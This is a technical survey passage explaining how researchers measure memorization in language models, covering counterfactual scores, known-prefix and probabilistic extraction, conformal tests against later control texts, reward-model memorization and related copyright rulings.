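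These figures don't estimate how often models memorize text that occurs once. The strings come from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), whose organizers chose strings that GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete exactly from a prefix of some length. The 51% is therefore the share of these extractable strings for which 50 tokens of prompt and 20 attempts were enough. It is also unclear whether every string occurs only once. Al Sahili and colleagues state that it does, as do Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, but the challenge's README guarantees only that each first half has a single continuation in the Pile, which would also be true of a passage that many pages copy in full.

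Yu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of decoding method, which stands in for the arg max, affects the results. On 1,000 of these strings, greedy decoding recovered 37.0%. Beam search keeps several partial continuations, so it comes closer to finding the most probable string. It recovered 50.6% when it kept two continuations and hardly more when it kept up to seven. So with the same model, the same prompts and k = 1, more than a tenth of the strings count as memorized or not depending on the decoding method.

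In a second experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues controlled the number of copies. They trained two small models further on Enron emails, including 2,000 that contained a phone number, then prompted the models with the text before the phone number. The table gives the share of phone numbers the models completed correctly, by how many copies of the email were in the added training data.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
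|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The increase from one copy to five is good evidence that the models learned many of the numbers from these emails. The results for a single copy are harder to interpret. Individual Enron employees often signed their emails with the same number, so a number in one target email could also be in other emails or earlier in the prompt, and the models might have seen these well-known emails before the additional training. The models' success rate before that training would have helped separate these explanations, but the results cover only the models after it.

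Barmina and colleagues ran a search more like the original one, using an index of the full training data. They generated 10,000 passages without a prompt from Comma, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found that 6.6% contained a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs exactly once in the data. This condition is stricter than k = 1, because it also excludes repetition within a document. Comma still trained on each such run about four times on average, since its training covered 2 trillion tokens from a dataset of 464 billion. Many of its long matches were licenses, code and pages built from templates, and a passage that differs from other copies of a template by only one name can also occur exactly once. The index can't show how many of these runs Comma would have produced if it hadn't trained on the one page containing each run.

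## Counterfactual memorization in language models, from 2021

To find out whether a model would have predicted a document without training on it, researchers have to train models without that document. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues did this for about two million documents at a time, using the random-subset method that Feldman and Zhang had developed on image classifiers. This method measures how well models predict a document they weren't trained on, whereas the k-eidetic definition counts copies and assumes that such models would fail.

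### The definition and a worked example

For a document x in a dataset D, the counterfactual memorization score is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

A is again the training algorithm, S is a random subset of D, and M measures how well a model does on x. Both averages run over the choice of subset and the random choices in training. If M is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, this is essentially the subset score from the image experiments.

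A document has no single label, so Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M, with the model predicting each token from the true text before it.

The table below gives invented accuracies on two documents for eight models, each trained on a random quarter of a news archive. One document is a report of a flood in a village, and the other is a page about stock options that a website generated from a template.

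| Model | Trained on the flood report? | Accuracy on it | Trained on the options page? | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.83 | no | 0.90 |
| 2 | no | 0.34 | no | 0.92 |
| 3 | no | 0.37 | yes | 0.94 |
| 4 | no | 0.31 | no | 0.91 |
| 5 | yes | 0.79 | no | 0.89 |
| 6 | no | 0.36 | yes | 0.92 |
| 7 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.90 |
| 8 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.88 |

The IN models for the flood report are models 1 and 5, with an average accuracy of 0.81. The six OUT models average 0.34, so the report scores 0.81 − 0.34 = 0.47. For the options page, the same eight models give an IN average of 0.93 and an OUT average of 0.90, so the score is 0.03. The models predict the options page much better than the flood report, but they do so whether or not they trained on it.

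An IN accuracy of 0.81 doesn't mean a model can recite the report. If each token had an independent 81% chance of being right, the model would get 50 in a row correct about once in 38,000 attempts. In practice the errors cluster, so a model may well be able to recite some passages, but the score doesn't show which ones.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues used three collections of English text: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and Wiki40B:en (Wikipedia). They took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) from each collection. They trained their 400 models, of about 112 million parameters each, for 60 epochs, each on a random quarter of these documents, so a document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models.

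Each of the 400 runs for one corpus used a quarter of the documents, so together they took as much computation as 100 runs on the whole corpus. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculations, 100 full runs would take 3.2 × 10²² operations, or about two months on 16 H100s. For a frontier model, 100 full runs would still take far too much computation.

As in the image experiments, training on subsets probably makes the scores higher on average than exact ones would be. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each corpus.

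| Corpus | Accuracy on training documents | Accuracy on validation documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 47.6% | 31.1% | 16.5 points |
| C4 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 16.3 points |
| Wiki40B:en | 66.4% | 49.6% | 16.8 points |

The link between Feldman's average score and the generalization gap also holds for per-token accuracy, so the last column is roughly the average counterfactual score in each corpus. The individual scores on RealNews are consistent with this, since only 0.5% of documents stayed below 0.1 throughout training and 85% never rose above 0.2. Most documents therefore peaked between 0.1 and 0.2, so a score of 0.15 is not unusual in this experiment.

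### Which texts score high and low

The highest scores went mostly to text in an unusual form. On RealNews, an old press release entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a page mixing English and Arabic scored 0.58, and a soup recipe with its list of ingredients also scored 0.58. Ordinary news reports of particular events scored lower, such as one about a Texas school withdrawing a student's suspension, which scored 0.28. Two real options pages from a template scored 0.036 each. Wikipedia's formulaic articles on small communities in Virginia, which differ little except in the names of the place and county, also scored near the bottom.

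Websites differed in the same way. Scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and for a television listings site. They were low for a commentary site that often quotes other news outlets, and for a site that fills in one template for every US postcode.

The hardest texts also scored low, because even the IN models failed to learn them. Many were badly formatted or in a foreign language. Some foreign-language texts therefore scored high and others low, depending on whether a model could learn them in 60 epochs.

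Zhang and colleagues plotted each score against the sum of the IN and OUT accuracies, which they call simplicity, and found the highest scores at intermediate values. This pattern arises partly because each accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. A document whose two accuracies add up to 0.2 or 1.8 can score at most 0.2, and a score of 1 is possible only when they add up to 1.

### Epochs and overfitting

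Memorization scores grew with training. On RealNews, the scores of 59% of documents rose at every stage the researchers checked, and they attributed every observed decrease to noise or to instability early in training. The number of documents with very high scores also kept growing.

Accuracy on the validation documents began to fall after about five epochs, the usual sign of overfitting. From then on, the growth in a document's score could come from the IN models learning it better or the OUT models getting worse at it, and the definition does not distinguish between the two.

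Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure for this reason, called contextual memorization. It compares the IN model's loss with the lowest loss that the OUT model reaches at any epoch. For both the counterfactual and contextual scores, they divide the difference in loss by the OUT loss used in the comparison. Suppose the OUT model's loss on a text falls to a low of 2.0 at epoch 5 and rises to 3.0 by epoch 60, when the IN model's loss is 1.0. At epoch 60, the counterfactual score is (3.0 − 1.0)/3.0, or 0.67, and the contextual score is (2.0 − 1.0)/2.0, or 0.50. They prove that the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score and never becomes positive before it.

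Someone trying to detect whether a text was in the training data can use any difference between IN and OUT models, even one caused by the OUT models getting worse. But the OUT model's best epoch is the fairer comparison for judging whether a model could have learned to predict the text from other documents.

### How many models give a stable ranking

To test how much the results depended on the number of models, Zhang and colleagues divided the 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents with each group, and compared the rankings. With six models per group, the rankings varied considerably. Agreement began to level off near 1 at about 96 models per group. Rankings from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with those from all 400, though this is slightly inflated because the 192 were among the 400.

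Image classifiers needed thousands of models partly because each model's answer was either right or wrong. Per-token accuracy is an average over many tokens, so it varies much less from run to run. If its standard deviation is 0.03, then 100 IN and 300 OUT models give a score with a standard deviation of about 0.0035. However, stable rankings show only that noise is low. A different subset size might produce a different ranking that is just as stable.

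### Rare details and common knowledge

The measure was meant to separate memorization of rare details from knowledge that many documents share, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Earlier studies had used rules of thumb to filter out common phrases. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a distinction from psychology between semantic memory (general knowledge) and episodic memory (particular events), and wanted models to have semantic memory without episodic memory.

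The results on repeated text support the approach. Of about 2 million RealNews documents, about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39, because a document's OUT models often train on its copies. Repeated text is instead the most memorized under tests that check whether a model's output appears in the training data. However, a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the other 98% of documents had no near-duplicates.

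Removing near-duplicates from C4 before training made no significant difference to the distribution of scores, perhaps because the filter removed only about 3% of documents. The filter missed some near-duplicates, including placeholder pages from a website for former school pupils that differ only in a person's name and school. These pages had low scores, between 0.02 and 0.04, as expected for text that is common in the training data.

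Averaging the score over a whole document can hide memorization of a short detail. On these pages, the only thing that other documents don't contain is the link between a person and a school, which takes up a few tokens. A model could memorize that link perfectly and the page's average would hardly change. Likewise, if a 500-token email contains a ten-token phone number that IN models always predict and OUT models never do, the number adds only 0.02 to the email's score. For a private detail inside ordinary text, it would be better to compute the score on the detail's tokens alone, which needs no further training.

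Rare form raises a document's score as much as rare content does, which is a problem at the top of the ranking. The recipe and the press release in capitals score high because few other documents look like them, whether or not anyone would mind a model repeating them. The events that the measure was meant to find mostly score in the middle of the range.

### Influence on other texts

As with images, the same models can also show how much one training example helps with another example. For texts, the counterfactual influence of training document x on document x′ is

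infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S]

Setting x′ equal to x gives the memorization score, which is why another name for it is self-influence.

For most validation documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference, but a few depended strongly on one or two training documents. The table gives four pairs from RealNews.

| Training and validation documents | Memorization score of the training document | Influence on the validation document |
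|---|---|---|
| The same Reuters report on archaeologists, at slightly different web addresses | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| An agency story about a former pope's book, on two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two reports of one ice hockey game | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Two reports of one recall of turkey meat | 0.209 | 0.036 |

When the training and validation documents are identical, the influence equals the memorization score. Influence shrinks as the texts diverge, and when it was below about 0.02, the researchers could see no relation between the paired documents. Their main result is that a training document generally needs a high memorization score to have a large influence on any validation document. Feldman's theory would suggest this, since a document adds little if its content is available elsewhere.

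But a high memorization score did not guarantee a large influence. The largest influences dropped off for documents that scored above 0.4. Many of these documents were low-quality text that a model could learn only by memorizing it, and memorizing it did not help with anything else. Others may have been useful for documents that the small validation set did not include.

In the image experiments, memorizing rare pictures helped with similar pictures, many of them from different sources. The evidence from text is weaker because the pairs with the largest influence were nearly all copies. These pairs are better evidence that the validation set overlapped with the training set than that memorization helps a model with new writing. Zhang and colleagues suspected that larger models might show strong influence between documents that share meaning but not wording, and suggested testing this on old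 and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

They also measured influence on 24,576 passages that Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had generated after training on RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on the validation documents. These figures measure how much a training document helped the small models predict Grover's output. They can point to a likely source for a passage, but they don't show that Grover would have written something else if it hadn't been trained on that source.

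### Sixty epochs and a single pass

Developers of large models usually train on most of their data once or a few times, so results from a small model trained 60 times on the same half a million documents may have little bearing on large models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this difference and explained that they wanted the models to fit the data well enough for memorization to appear.

Later evidence suggests that the objection is serious. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of datasets drawn from C4. They studied membership inference, which means guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Their attack compares the model's loss on the text with the losses of IN and OUT models, so it depends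 on the same difference as the counterfactual score. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

After a single pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, success ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by model size. Success rose from 0.57 after the first epoch to 0.80 after the last in a separate ten-epoch run with a 140-million-parameter model. A 44-million-parameter model reached 0.62 after training on a dataset once and 0.74 after training on half of that dataset twice. One pass therefore leaves a faint but detectable trace of many texts, and repetition quickly strengthens it.

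The model was unlikely to reproduce even the texts that were easiest to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. Even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 attempts, each prompting the model with the first 50 tokens, for a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

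The sizes of the scores from 60 epochs, and the share of documents above any cut-off, therefore don't carry over to a model that trains once on a huge corpus. More data should also lower the scores, because it improves the OUT models. Ghosh and colleagues saw counterfactual scores fall as they enlarged their training sets from 16 to 1,024 strings of an artificial language. It is less clear whether the ranking would change. Templates should score low in either case, but even the IN models may need many repetitions to learn the capitals and the tables, so these might also score low after one pass.

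### Where the measure is affordable

Hayes and colleagues showed that a well-funded laboratory can now train this many models of moderate size. Their largest setting used 128 comparison models with about a billion parameters each. At six operations per parameter per token, training them took roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations, which would take about a month on 16 H100s.

Most groups work on a much smaller scale. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, needed counterfactual scores to check a measure that takes less computation. They removed one sequence at a time from WikiText and retrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 each time, which they could do for only 50 sequences. They call the approach impractical for production models. Training just one IN and one OUT model gives an estimate that is right on average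 but noisy, as *TRAP* (2026) points out.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, takes much less compute. Developers also often fine-tune for several epochs, so repetition is less of an objection. But the existing model may already have been trained on some of the same texts, in which case the OUT models have been trained on them too, and the score measures only what fine-tuning added. Feldman and Zhang ran into the same problem when they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier.

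Researchers may also use too few models to save compute. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned ten classifiers for each of four languages on medical sentences. Most scores were close to zero. More than 95% of the Spanish sentences scored below 0.02, while a few French ones exceeded 0.15. They attribute such differences to the languages, but the cause could equally be the pretrained models, which differed for each language. If each classifier left out a random fifth of the sentences, the average sentence had two OUT models, and about a tenth of the sentences had none. The classifiers were also trained to sort sentences by length, so the scores measure memorization of length labels rather than wording.

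Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) do not use OUT models. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, they count a sequence as memorized if the fine-tuned model can complete it from its first 50 tokens and the original model could not. This test takes one fine-tuning run instead of dozens, and they could apply it to a million sequences at a time. However, unlike an OUT model, the original model has not trained on the rest of the fine-tuning data. If a thousand other examples share a sequence's template, an OUT model would learn the template from them, and the sequence would have a low counterfactual score despite passing this test.

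### Reward models

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the measure to an important kind of fine-tuned model. A reward model gives a number to a chatbot's response, and developers then train the chatbot to earn high numbers. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, the response that a person preferred and one that the person did not. If it gives these responses the numbers r⁺ and r⁻, the probability it assigns to the person's choice is

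p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

The probability p is 0.5 when both responses get the same number, and 0.88 when the preferred response's number is 2 higher. The counterfactual score of a pair is the average p from reward models trained on that pair minus the average p from those that were not.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community Alignment with about 137,000. For each dataset, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, 25 times, including each pair in 20 runs and leaving it out of five. To save computation, they adjusted a number of parameters equal to only about 2% of the model's total. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one epoch, but they trained for three so that memorization would show.

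The researchers also removed all of a person's pairs together, because an OUT model could otherwise have learned that person's tastes from the remaining pairs. The score therefore includes what the model learns about a pair from the same person's other choices, so it is closer to the effect of removing a person than of removing a pair. They considered this risk and found that scores varied much more within people than between them.

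They warn of "potentially large variance in our estimates" because they have only five OUT models. If the probability for a pair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over five OUT models has a standard deviation of 0.09, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.10. That is too imprecise to decide whether a particular pair is memorized, given that high scores were rare in both datasets. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable, but less reliable than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs share the same 25 models and therefore some of the same errors.

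The study's conclusions concern such large groups. Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as the length and politeness of the responses, then trained a small network to predict the scores from these features. The network explained 39% of the variance on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. They suggest that noise in the scores may be one reason these figures are not higher.

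Scores tended to be high where people had strongly preferred one response. The researchers consider this wasteful because an ideal reward model would memorize the close calls and infer the obvious ones. On PRISM, the training procedure may explain part of the effect because it took the strength of each preference into account. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where training did not use preference strength.

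The reward models also memorized peculiarities of the datasets. On PRISM, the best predictor of a pair's score was which of 21 chatbots had written the responses. On Community Alignment, scores were high for people with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer responses and ones that complied with the request, and they had to memorize the cases where someone preferred a short answer or a refusal.

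As a check, the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. They could do only ten runs, which left two OUT models per pair, so they drew no separate conclusions from the new scores. However, the new scores correlated strongly with the first set, which would be unlikely if either set were mostly noise.

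## Extraction from known prefixes and the need for a baseline, from 2022

Verhoeven and colleagues could manage only ten training runs for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and leading language models are far larger. Researchers studying a leading model usually have only the one version that its developer trained. If they also have a sample of its training data, they can give the model the start of a training text and see whether it continues with the rest. This test is called known-prefix extraction, or discoverable extraction in many papers. Its prompts come from the training data, so it avoids the search for prompts that limited the GPT-2 study.

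### The definition and its first results

Carlini and colleagues define extractability in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a string p of k tokens directly followed by s, and the model produces s by greedy decoding when prompted with p. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Here k is the length of the prompt, whereas in k-eidetic memorization it is a number of documents.

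They preferred this definition to counterfactual memorization, which requires training hundreds or thousands of models and is therefore impractical for large language models. Their test only requires generating text, but they estimated that running it on GPT-J's whole training set, the 800 gigabytes of the Pile, would take a single chip more than 30 years. They therefore tested samples of about 50,000 sequences, which took a few hours.

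In each test, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, or about 25 words, without error. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated sequences, so the main results come from a second sample with equal numbers of sequences at each level of repetition. Within the GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, a model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of this sample. The share completed also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence. GPT-J completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450.

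These percentages are high because the sample is full of repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, GPT-J correctly completed the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases, and the smallest model in the family did so in 4%. Size is also a poor predictor of how much text models from different families can complete. OPT was trained on a partly different dataset with duplicates removed, and its 66-billion-parameter model completed less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters.

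Larger models are better at predicting text they have never trained on, and a longer prompt makes any text easier to predict, so extraction could rise with model size and prompt length without more memorization. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web pages. It completed about 6% of the second sample, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. Most of GPT-2's completions were number sequences, repetition and common phrases. The estimate that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile excludes text that the largest GPT-2 could complete.

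GPT-2 was a makeshift OUT model here. It may have trained on some of the same web pages as GPT-Neo, which would make the baseline too high. It also hadn't learned what GPT-Neo could from the rest of the Pile, such as the conventions of computer code, which would make the baseline too low.

### From a yes-or-no test to a probability

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, and one token can decide which. Suppose a model has to finish a phone number in five tokens, and gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9. In the fourth position, a wrong token has the other 0.6. Greedy decoding always takes the wrong token, so the number is not extractable from this prompt. With sampling, the probability of producing the whole number in one attempt is

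0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

Hayes and colleagues proposed reporting this probability, or the number of attempts it implies, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For at least one success with probability c, the number of attempts must satisfy

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − r)

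For the phone number, 11 attempts give a 95% chance of success. For a text of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, r is about 0.005, and the same chance of success takes about 580 attempts. If each token has a probability of 0.5, it takes more than 10¹⁵ attempts.

Researchers can calculate r without sampling any continuations, by running the model once over the true text and multiplying the probabilities of each token. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 texts by sampling 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in the tokens of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

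The phone number is invented, but Hayes and colleagues found a similar case in Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The true token ranked first at 49 of the 50 positions in a continuation and second at the remaining one. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the true text, while sampling produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, describe other training texts that greedy decoding misses although the model has memorized almost every token.

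Across 10,000 texts from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, and unlimited sampling could extract about 9%. The second figure stays below 100% because Hayes and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which ruled out any text containing a less probable token. The choice of test can also change which model has the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo's rate was higher for any given number of sampling attempts. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* warns more generally that researchers choose the settings of extraction tests arbitrarily and that these choices strongly affect the reported rates.

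Exact matching is another such setting. Allowing a few wrong tokens makes the calculation much harder, because a researcher must add up the probabilities of a huge number of slightly different texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per text. Their search method gives a lower limit on the probability using about as much computation as 20 samples.

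A test that allows hundreds of thousands of attempts may also count lucky guesses as memorization. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran it on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that Pythia had not trained on. For 0.3% of these emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the continuation within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron texts. The two collections also differ in style, so some of this gap could exist because Enron's office emails are easier to predict.

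### The assumption that an untrained model would fail

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) explained the purpose of such comparisons in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. Feldman's score is a difference, p − q, but a known-prefix test measures only p, success after training on the example. Treating the result as memorization assumes that q, success without that training, is zero. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings, which a model is very unlikely to produce by greedy decoding without training on them. For short or simple strings, the test does not separate memorization from how easy the string is to predict.

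In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much the length matters. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters and public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. The table gives the share of passages that the model continued exactly with greedy decoding.

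| Length of the continuation | Passages in the training data | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

Most successes with a single token are ordinary prediction. With ten tokens, the success rate on later passages is about 24% of the rate on training passages, and Cooper and colleagues call that share of the apparent extractions false positives. Every passage in the middle column was in the training data, so "false" means that the model would probably have succeeded on about that many without training on them, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. With 50 tokens, the model completed only one of the later passages, and that one contained text from before the cut-off. For Wikipedia passages of this length, q is close to zero on average.

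Feldman's average memorization score equals the gap between performance on training examples and performance on fresh ones. If the later passages are otherwise like the earlier ones, the difference between the two columns, 5.7 points for ten tokens, therefore estimates that score without any retraining. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, scoring all 10,000 passages at 100 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than three minutes on one H100.

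Even when the average is near zero, there are exceptions, such as lists of consecutive numbers. Liu and colleagues also found that models could complete long passages even after every exact copy was deleted.

### "Repeat after me" prompts

The need for a comparison is most obvious when the prompt contains the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later ones. Anyone who tested only the training passages might mistake 70.1% for a very high rate of memorization. The study of GPT-2 had excluded such prompts. With a comparison group, researchers don't have to decide which prompts are fair, because a prompt that contains the answer raises both rates.

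The same problem can arise in a method that people have used seriously, which counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce a 17-token quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, years after the model's training. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but success with this method isn't evidence that it did.

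### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turned the matched comparison into a statistical test. The researcher collects N control passages that resemble the passage in question but were not in the training data, and scores all of them in the same way, for example by the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. The conformal p-value of the passage is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

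Suppose there are 19 controls, and the three highest scores among them are 0.020, 0.004 and 0.001. A passage that scores 0.030 scores higher than all of them, so its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If a passage scores 0.002, two controls score higher, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If the passage were just another control, each of the 20 places in the ranking would be equally likely, so it would come first one time in 20. A researcher who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore claim it for at most 5% of passages that the model never trained on. A lower error rate requires more controls, because 19 controls can't give a p-value below 0.05. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

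With the 5,000 later Wikipedia passages as controls, an error rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at the fifth-highest control score. For ten-token continuations, that score was 0.95, so a training passage counted only if the model gave its continuation a probability near 1. For 50-token continuations, it was about 0.000009. After subtracting the 0.1% error rate, Cooper and colleagues could claim memorization for 1.06% of the training passages with ten tokens and 2.64% with 50. The model reproduces long continuations less often, but they provide more evidence of memorization because controls so rarely score high.

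The effect of model size at least partly remains after the comparison. In a version of the experiment that sampled from all tokens, the rate for 50-token continuations was 2.7% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 3.7% for both the 13-billion and 32-billion ones. When Cooper and colleagues allowed an error rate of 10%, the largest model had the highest rate, at 23%, compared with 20% and 16% for the other two.

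### Thresholds for books

Questions about a single book need a different procedure because its overlapping passages are not a random sample. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the training data ends. They first removed quotations of earlier text from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored every 50-token passage in each book, given the 50 tokens before it. The highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, became the threshold for the older one.

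| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | a single passage |

A probability as small as 10⁻²¹ can still be evidence of memorization. Over 50 tokens, it is an average of about 0.38 per token, and no passage of the newer Dan Brown novel had a higher probability. The thresholds also differ greatly between kinds of text. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would be far above the threshold for any of these books and far below the one for Wikipedia. A single threshold for all text would therefore be too strict for novels or too lenient for encyclopedias.

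Nobody could extract most of these passages by sampling. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of producing it requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may be wrong.

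The difference between 12.3% and 68.5% could matter in court. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that American copyright law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Courts elsewhere have so far disagreed. In 2025, a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT contained song lyrics it could reproduce, while an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training pictures.

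### What the conformal test leaves open

A passage that clears the threshold is evidence that the model memorized it or a close variant. A passage that falls short could still be memorized, since another prompt might extract it, so the test limits false positives but not false negatives.

The error rate is also an average over passages. Among 5,000 passages that a model never trained on, a rate of 0.1% allows about five false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that they would need about five million controls to keep the chance of even one false claim at 0.1%. The error rate can also be higher for some kinds of text than for others. A rare list of consecutive numbers would easily pass the threshold even if the model had never trained on it, and the guarantee would still hold as long as such lists were just as rare among the controls.

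The baseline is reliable only if the controls closely match the training texts, and for Wikipedia the obvious difference is the date. An entry from 2022 may describe people and events that many other web pages in the training data also cover, while an entry from 2024 is more likely to concern something absent from that data. That would make the controls harder to predict and set the threshold too low, so some general knowledge would be counted as memorization. The problem is probably small for 50-token continuations, since knowing the facts seldom determines the exact wording, and larger for 10-token ones.

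Training text among the controls causes the opposite error, an underestimate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 training passages among their 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the measured rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest error rate, 0.02%.

The test also measures something different from Feldman's definition. Its controls are supposed to have no near-duplicates in the training data, so it compares training on at least one version of a text with training on none. If a hundred websites carry the same passage, the passage can clear the threshold by a wide margin even though each copy has a leave-one-out score close to zero.

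### The prior-aware metric

Tiwari and colleagues proposed another way to discount predictable text in February 2026, which compares prompts instead of passages. Their prior-aware metric counts a continuation s of a training prefix p as memorized if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

where P(s) is the average probability of s after random prefixes from the training data, and m and n are cut-offs. Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" with a probability of 0.02. If "John Doe" has an average probability of 0.0001 after random prefixes, the ratio is 200. A rare name with the same 0.02 and an average of 0.00000001 has a ratio of two million. With n set at 1,000, only the rare name counts as memorized.

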